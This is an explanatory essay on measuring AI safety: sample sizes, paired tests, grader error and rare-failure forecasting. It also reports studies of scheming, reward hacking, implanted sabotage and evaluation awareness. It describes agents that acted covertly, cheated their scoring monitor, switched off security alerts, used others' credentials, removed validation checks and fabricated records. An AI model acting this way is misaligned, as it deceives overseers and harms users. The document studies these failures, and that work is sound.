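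Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval to account for the similarity of results within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the correction needs a fair number of groups. In Qiu's most concentrated tests, a related method that resamples whole groups produced intervals that were far too narrow, because there were too few groups to estimate how much groups differ.

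Repetition still reduces the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller warns against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. This can also change the average score. In a safety test, it could hide a failure that happens in one answer out of ten, since the model would nearly always give its most likely answer.

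### Giving both models the same tasks

A developer can measure an improvement more precisely with the same number of tasks by giving both models the same ones. Some tasks are hard for almost any model, and a paired comparison prevents one model from scoring lower because it happened to get more of them.

If the two models that failed 20 and 10 of 1,000 tasks were tested on the same tasks, and both failed 7 of them, then only the old model failed 13 tasks and only the new one failed 3. Only these 16 tasks help to separate the models, because both models had the same result on each of the other 984. If the models were equally safe, each of the 16 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would come up about 2% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. An unpaired comparison of the same totals couldn't rule out zero improvement.

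The advantage of a paired test depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If the models had failed none of the same tasks, the split would be 20 to 10, which would happen by chance about 10% of the time. OpenAI's simulation gave both models the same tasks, but a paired test would need the number of tasks on which both were flagged, as well as the totals of 73 and 34.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance of the difference between two models roughly in half. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would then take about 1,200 tasks instead of 2,300. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, pairing lowered the smallest difference that would count as significant from 11 points to 8. Also averaging each model's answers over repeated attempts lowered it to between 2 and 4 points.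 Rare safety failures may overlap less between models than wrong answers on a coding test do, in which case pairing would help less.

### Reporting the best of many metrics

A 5% error rate applies to one comparison. If a developer tests a new model on 20 independent metrics and nothing has really changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one metric shows a significant improvement, and a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant change in either direction. A developer who publishes only the best result can therefore report an improvement fairly often when there was none.

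The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of metrics. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so 20 tests at 0.25% each keep it to 5% at most. With this stricter threshold, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% on one of those metrics would take about 4,400 tasks per model, up from 2,300.

A developer can avoid most of this burden by naming one main metric in advance. The statistical plan of *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, names the rate of unsafe, overconfident answers. It uses McNemar's test for paired results and does not correct the main metric for multiple comparisons. For the secondary results, it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those declared significant.

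Choosing the main metric before the test matters because developers have many to choose from. OpenAI's simulation alone supported three different verdicts on Astra, depending on which flags one counts. The serious flags would have been a sensible main metric, but readers can only be sure that a metric wasn't picked for its result if the developer named it in advance.

### When the grader makes mistakes

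The formulas so far take every recorded failure as real, but a language model usually does the grading. If it correctly flags a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of acceptable answers, then

recorded rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. A fall in the true failure rate from 2% to 1% is then recorded as a fall from 3.8% to 2.9%. The halving looks like an improvement of less than a quarter, and detecting it takes about 6,500 tasks per model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to decide whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a limit despite such errors. Evaluators first estimate the grader's two rates from a calibration set, then adjust the cutoff that the recorded failure rate must meet.

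The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions also affect results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors left out this variation and were 53–70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology, so the intervals should have been about two to three times as wide. Adding tasks doesn't fix this, because it narrows the interval without correcting for the choice of grader.

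### What developers report

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends that developers report each score with its standard error and the number of questions, and use clustered standard errors when questions are related. Miller also recommends averaging scores over several answers to each question, comparing models question by question, and checking in advance whether a test is large enough to answer the developer's research question.

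In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how three leading developers reported tests for chemical and biological risks in spring 2025. All three had used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which came out half a year after Miller's paper, did not. Three reports on one kind of risk are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

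*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) also found that 21 of 28 reports of results in research on hiring fairness gave a single number with no measure of variability. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined a random sample of 198 model cards (the short documents that accompany published models) for models further trained for a particular purpose. Only three gave results from more than one training run, and none reported how often training runs fail. A developer could train ten versions, release the safest and publish its score. That score would probably overstate the safety of the next version trained the same way.

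An outsider could calculate the missing intervals by rerunning the tests, but often lacks the details to do so. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 100,000 published results from benchmarks of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where both a developer and an outside group had reported a result, the outside groups supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers 0.0%. In academic research too, few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests to compare models.

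### When a test finds no failures

If a model fails none of its tasks, the ordinary formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises Miller's recommendations partly for this reason. It shows that the formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), becomes unreliable in tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

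In their simulations with 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. That small shortfall is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, whereas developers hope for failure rates near zero. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without failing, which would produce an interval of 0% to 0% and miss the true rate.

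Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. For example, AISI counted 2 malicious samples out of 500 for Astra. The ordinary formula gives a range from −0.15% to 0.95%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4%.

For a test with no failures, there is a simple approximation called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

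(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A test of 300 tasks with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. In OpenAI's simulation, neither model received a level 4 flag, the most serious kind, in 54,218 tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate of such flags could still be as high as about 55 per million tasks.

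Suppose a failure happens once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it, since 0.999999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.99, but a billion uses would produce it about 1,000 times. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a developer would need three million tasks without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure turned up. Developers of driverless cars need so many miles of driving to show that their cars are safe for the same reason.

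The rule also gives too low a bound when runs of the same scenario are correlated. If 100 scenarios run 20 times each produce no failures, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. With the earlier correlation of 0.3, a bound of around 1% would be more realistic.

### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

Few developers can run three million realistic tasks before a release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get more information from a small test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is how likely the query was to make the model fail. An ordinary test records only whether the model did fail. For example, a model may refuse a request for a chemical weapon recipe on the first try and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it on another.

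A few unusually dangerous queries often account for most of the risk, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern in how the worst queries get worse. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n, approximately,

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

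With invented numbers, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the recipe, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds falls by a third, from six to four. If each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another third, the worst query in 10,000 should succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer can forecast this from a test of 1,000 queries, even if the model refused every one.

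Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, the share was 72%. The average error across that range was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Overestimates are preferable in a safety test, but in a related experiment they report that the overestimates grew as the forecasts extrapolated further.

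Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but only roughly indicates whether an answer contains useful instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. Its predictions of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time.

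A developer could use such forecasts to anticipate a failure that the test would miss. They can't show that a new model fails half as often as its predecessor, because a tenfold error would hide a twofold difference. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times as large as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the pattern a million-fold, and nobody has checked whether it holds that far.

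The method also depends on the test queries resembling the real ones. In the experiments, both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. The rule of three has the same limitation. If 10,000 ordinary questions produce no failures, the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to ordinary questions, not to questions from someone trying to break the model's safeguards.

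## Which safety measures have been shown to work in controlled experiments?

A test with enough tasks can establish that a new model fails less often than its predecessor, but not why. To isolate one safety measure, a developer can give the same tests to two copies of a model, only one of which has the measure. The effect of the measure is

effect = failure rate of the untreated copy − failure rate of the treated copy.

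The copies of the model start out identical, so a difference in initial capability can't explain why the treated copy scores better. Medical researchers can't copy patients, so they assign them to groups at random, which makes the groups similar on average. AI researchers have to do the same when they study the people who use a model.

Comparing treated and untreated copies of the same model can still mislead. If the treated copy practised on the test's own tasks, it may have learned little beyond the answers. Extra training of any kind can also change a model's behaviour, so a careful experimenter would train a third copy for equally long on neutral material as a control. A measure that works on one model may also do little for another. For example, OpenAI's confirmation policy helped Sol far more than Astra.

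### Training models not to act covertly

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing a different goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt with Apollo Research to train scheming out of two models, o3 and o4-mini. A secret goal is hard to observe, so the researchers counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. For example, an agent might notice a bug in its own work and leave it out of its report.

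The researchers used a treatment called deliberative alignment, which trained the models to read a short anti-scheming specification and reason about it before acting. The specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The model should report any violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. After training, the models quoted these principles in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI hoped that models would apply general principles in new situations, whereas punishing particular acts might only teach them not to get caught.

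The test set consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. Separate researchers built them with other methods and for other kinds of use, so that they would differ from the training tasks. The untreated o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases and the treated copy in 0.4%. For o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. Both rates fell by a factor of about 30, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain this because the tests were new to the models.

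OpenAI describes the remaining failures as "rare but serious". A rate of 0.4% is one case in 250, and a developer can't tell from the average whether those cases are scattered or come from a few settings where the model still fails often.

Training also reduced deception by a smaller factor in a test closer to everyday use. The test uses conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, in which a model might, for instance, claim to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of 2.2. This is a larger fall in percentage points (17.2, compared with 12.6 for o3), but the trained model still deceived in about one conversation in seven. OpenAI cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and that it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

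One possible reason for the fall in covert actions is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The treated models showed more of it than the untreated ones. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the chain of thought, and rarer when they inserted it. Awareness therefore probably accounts for some of the fall, though OpenAI doesn't say how much.

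A model's measured rate of covert action could fall simply because it recognises more tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model acts covertly in 15% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in 3% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests before training and 60% afterwards, its overall rate falls from 12.6% to 7.8%, although its behaviour within each group hasn't changed. But even if it recognised every test, it would still act covertly 3% of the time, so awareness alone couldn't bring the rate down to 0.4%. One could do the same calculation for o3 using its real rates for aware and unaware runs, before and after training.

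OpenAI found that models' awareness of being tested also rises during ordinary capability training. A developer that compared this year's model with last year's might therefore see fewer covert actions even if it had done nothing about scheming. Comparing the safety-trained model with an untreated copy avoids this problem, but it doesn't control for the increase in awareness that comes from the safety training itself.

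A worse possibility is that the training taught the models to scheme more carefully. The scores would look the same in either case. OpenAI tried to tell the two apart by reading the models' chain of thought, which works only as long as models write down their reasoning openly, so OpenAI urges developers to preserve that transparency.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design the treatment, a job done by people in the OpenAI experiment. The study came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes slightly more modest claims. It drops "reliably" from the title and describes the models' general capability as "largely" preserved, rather than preserved.

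The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them worked in parallel on one kind of failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the score and build on the method. They never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

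The untrained model was the baseline. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score).

One model, for example, began with a score of 0.577 on a test of whether its answers stick to a source document, which left a gap of 0.423 to a perfect score. If training had raised the score to 0.75, it would have closed 0.173 / 0.423, or 41%, of that gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

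Chen and colleagues report the following results for the best method against each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and neglects what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
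| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in a disguised form | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
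| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, so they could overstate the improvement. The researchers therefore kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, which tested the same kind of failure on different material, such as a new dataset or task format. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Some of these hidden tests were much more demanding than others. For deception, the hidden test was a separate benchmark, but for power seeking it was a set of unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were optimising.

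The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test to provoke bad behaviour. The treated models did better than the untreated ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark because the researchers had used that benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to examine further, and they did not use Petri to select anything. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

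All ten reported methods also lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In one case, the score on school mathematics fell by 10 points. The methods still passed the study's capability check, which a method failed only if the whole confidence interval for the trained model lay below that of the untrained one. The tests were too small for this check to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't show that capability is unchanged.

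### Agents against people

A comparison with the untrained model shows that a method helps, but not whether a person would have found a better one. To find out, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented each idea, trained the model three times with it and scored it in the same way as the agents' methods.

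The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Scoring by geometric mean may partly explain this, because a proposal that helps on three benchmarks but not the fourth scores zero, and its author had no chance to see the result and revise the proposal.

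This is the main reason the researchers don't call it a direct comparison. The agents could try something, look at the score and try again, while the people submitted a proposal and never learned how it did. Also, the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be about 3 points too high. The researchers add that people at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

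A fair comparison would give the agents and the human participants the same number of attempts, or perhaps the same budget. An equal budget would favour the agents, which cost about $4 an hour each to run, while the human participants received $150 an hour. The study does show that agents can search through many methods cheaply when a computer can score the results. People would still have to choose the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues expect them to refine the best methods as well.

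Another part of the study is better controlled. The researchers gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, with everything else the same. The two groups ended up with similar scores. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same human-written research before they began. It only suggests that one more idea from an experienced researcher made little difference.

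The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts was included in the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

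The study's last experiment was closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test, and the gap to the released model could well be wider on other measures.

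All of this depends on benchmarks for the failures in question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on tasks without a reliable score could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was aligned. Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusion to failures that researchers can already measure.

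### A control group without AI

In an uplift study, the control group consists of people who don't have access to the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of summer 2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that represent skills with both legitimate and harmful uses. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

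The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

About as many novices completed the sequence with only the internet as with the help of AI. Without the internet-only control group, the trial would have shown only that four novices succeeded with AI, and many readers would have taken this as a sign of danger. Participants' impressions would have been a poor substitute for the control group. During the study, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced that they helped.

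However, only nine of the 153 people succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models preventing three-quarters of successes or multiplying them by more than two and a half. If 66 of 1,000 novices completed the sequence without AI, the upper end of the interval would mean about 170 of 1,000 completing it with AI. A policymaker would probably respond very differently to such an increase than to a three-quarters reduction.

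The trial was too small mainly because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, a trial would need about 320 people per group, by the standard formula, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The forecasts were wrong about both the baseline and the effect, which is a good reason to measure what people can do without AI rather than estimate it.

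Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with language models as without AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the language models helped at all. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results make a modest benefit more likely than not. But the researchers devised the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered beforehand.

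On one task, whether the difference between groups was statistically significant depended on which participants were counted. Among everyone assigned to a group, 68.8% of people with language models completed the task, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. However, if people dropped out of the two groups for different reasons, excluding them from the second comparison weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

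The trial provides a baseline for testing a safety measure, although it did not test one itself. A third group could use the same models with the classifiers switched on. If the models raise novices' success rate by only a few percentage points, a safeguard could lower it by at most that much, and detecting such a small difference would require a far larger trial. The findings would also apply only to the models tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are likely to improve.

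### Auditing games as a measure of progress

These experiments use different measures, so a fall in covert actions, a share of a gap closed and a ratio of success rates can't be added together. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that the lack of a common measure holds alignment research back. Architecture researchers can check whether a model predicts text better, which almost everyone accepts as progress, but alignment researchers often can't tell whether a project is going well. The field relies on a few influential people to decide what is worth doing.

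Marks, who works at Anthropic, proposes a metric for alignment auditing, the investigation of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. It is based on auditing games, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and investigators who don't know the flaw try to find it. A human investigator can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh hundreds of times. Researchers can therefore run a controlled comparison by giving copies of the same agent the same games, with and without a new tool, to see whether the tool raises the agent's success rate.

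The idea grew out of Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), which introduced three such agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later built a larger set of games in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, into language models in four ways, producing 56 models. They also trained all the models not to confess. The published success rates are as follows.

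| Agent | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator | Uncover one model's hidden goal | 13% of runs |
| Many investigators with pooled findings | Uncover the same hidden goal | 42% of runs |
| Test builder | Write a test that separates models with a given flaw from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Bring implanted behaviours to light | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| AuditBench investigator using only conversation | Identify the hidden behaviour | about 37% of runs |
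| AuditBench investigator with the best tools | Identify the hidden behaviour | over 50% of runs |

These results depend on how each experiment was run and scored. The rise from 13% to 42% came from running many agents and combining their findings, not from a better agent. If four independent investigators each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would be right 43% of the time, but somebody would still have to work out which one. The red-teaming agent found seven behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. In AuditBench, the investigator may submit up to ten guesses about a model and succeeds if any of them is correct. A developer auditing a real model would have to check every guess.

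AuditBench has produced the kind of finding Marks hoped for. Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool revealed evidence of the hidden behaviour when used by itself. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator, so someone who had tested only the tools would have recommended some of the wrong ones. The investigator would use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary conversation, or it would follow a false lead.

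An average success rate can also hide failures, as another game at Anthropic showed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, though not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations hid it. The harmless models used as the baseline also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released model did, so the saboteurs' average scores didn't stand out.

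### Artificial flaws

The weakness that worries Marks most is that researchers plant these flaws themselves. They need a known flaw to tell whether an auditor has found everything, but Marks's post warns of a "huge risk" that the field will develop techniques that work only, or mainly, on artificially flawed models. The original game illustrates this risk. Its model had gone through an unusual training process that made it less coherent than a normal model, and the training data included documents that more or less spelled out its hidden goal, so an auditor who found one had nearly solved the game.

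AuditBench gives some support to this worry. Models that learned a behaviour from documents about it were much easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. If the method of implanting a flaw matters this much, a flaw that nobody implanted could be much harder to find, or possibly easier. A 50% success rate on these games therefore can't be used to estimate how many real flaws an audit would catch.

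Marks suggests also using accidental flaws discovered after release, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. It would be more convincing if an agent could find this flaw without hints, though such cases include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

When Marks wrote, there was also only one high-quality game for open-ended audits. Anthropic's team had used it both to develop its agent and to test it, which Marks calls "a massive no-no". Marks estimates that the game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to make, and that a similar one would now take one and a half to three months. Other teams could not use the original, but somebody posted an open-source replication in December 2025, according to the forum listing *AI auditing*. AuditBench has since added many more models, but each has an implanted flaw.

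Outsiders also have doubts about audits of real models. In a critique of developers' alignment assessments, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research left open whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year after the critique.

### Can researchers choose the problems in advance?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole project in a reply to Marks. Ngo considers "numbers-go-up science" a contradiction in terms, because great advances introduce new concepts that nobody can score on a scale made for the old ones. Ngo also argues that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. Ngo argues that if physicists had settled on a metric after Galileo, they would have missed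 most of what followed.

Ngo also believes that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. In Ngo's view, young researchers should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than optimise a proxy that somebody else designed. Marks wants to reduce the field's confusion, but Ngo considers that confusion appropriate while the field doesn't yet understand its subject.

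Marks replied that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can. The physicists who built the atomic bomb showed that their theories were sound by causing a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none and doesn't want researchers to introduce metrics everywhere. The proposal concerns one particular metric, and Marks asked critics to explain what was wrong with it. Marks thinks Ngo's argument counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a score.

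In this narrower dispute, Marks seems to have the better argument. Ngo's examples show that a metric can't be used to predict a revolution in a field, but an auditor still has to choose between tools this year, and AuditBench helps with that choice. Ngo's warning is stronger if people start to treat the success rate as a measure of overall alignment, because the rate would rise if investigators got better at finding implanted flaws, even if new models had as many flaws as before.

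Other replies discussed the metric. Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher, expected most techniques to succeed on a given model either almost always or almost never, so he thought a rise from 50% to 60% would matter much less than a tool that obviously helps a lot. Some later results fit this pattern. For one group of AuditBench models that quietly argue against AI regulation, one tool raised the investigator's success rate from 0% to 88%, a jump mostly hidden in the overall averages. Marks takes gradual improvements more seriously than Roger, but agrees that building good flawed models is the hard part.

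Ryan Greenblatt generally liked the proposal but worried most that the games would differ too much from the dangerous cases. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can often expose a model just by provoking it in conversation. Greenblatt doesn't expect provocation to work on the systems that worry him most, and a tool that works in today's games might be of little use against them.

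## Do test results predict behaviour in real use?

Even a large, carefully controlled test takes place in an environment its designers built, and a developer also needs to know what the model will do everywhere else. OpenAI investigates this with static evaluations, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour.

OpenAI often writes a static evaluation after it has identified a failure. Its current set covers, for example, whether an agent gets around an explicit denial, hides an obstacle from the user or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Such tests are good for comparing models and noticing when a known problem comes back, but the failure rate depends on how the designers worded the tasks. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3.4% of cases in one test when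 its instructions stated its goal mildly, and in 21% when they stated it strongly. Neither number estimates how often GPT-5 deceives people who give it ordinary work.

Observing a model in real use shows how often it fails there, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. One agent inside OpenAI was told by a user not to send Slack messages, took this to cover monitoring notifications, and switched off security alerts. When its staff began using a long-running model, OpenAI also saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. However, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next.

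The auditor agents use a lot of computing power to change a task or its environment, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These findings show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen. Suppose an auditor tries 5,000 versions of a task, building each time on what seemed to work, and the model misbehaves in 50 of the last 100. That 50% rate applies to situations the auditor designed to cause misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often users create similar ones. As RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes, the results also depend on the auditors' access and resources, so auditors with more resources could find more failures in an unchanged model.

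### A test that made models look worse

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, two researchers whose study OpenAI relies on, found in November 2026 that six models were worse at heeding warnings in a test than in real use. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, they compared the test results with similar real cases from de-identified Codex logs, and the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

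In 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they guessed the opposite purpose, resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model looking for planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it finds, and ignoring the warning was the wrong response in this test.

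Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap. The overall success rate was 46.1%. It would have been about 15 points higher if every attempt had done as well as those with the right guess, but that is much less than the largest gap. Hsu and Arnesen also matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the warnings in real work may have been easier to recognise, or heeding them may have had smaller downsides for the model.

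Even so, OpenAI found that models with better scores on this test tended to do better in real use. Test scores can be wrong for every model and still rank the models correctly if the error is about the same for each. Here, the gap between the test and real use varied by 27 points. To use invented numbers, a model that heeds 50% of warnings in the test and 60% in use would rank above one that heeds 40% in the test and 77% in use, despite doing worse in use. A small lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safer. The comparison also covers only six models, so a rank correlation below about 0.89 would not be statistically significant at the usual two-sided 5% level.

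### What models know about the test

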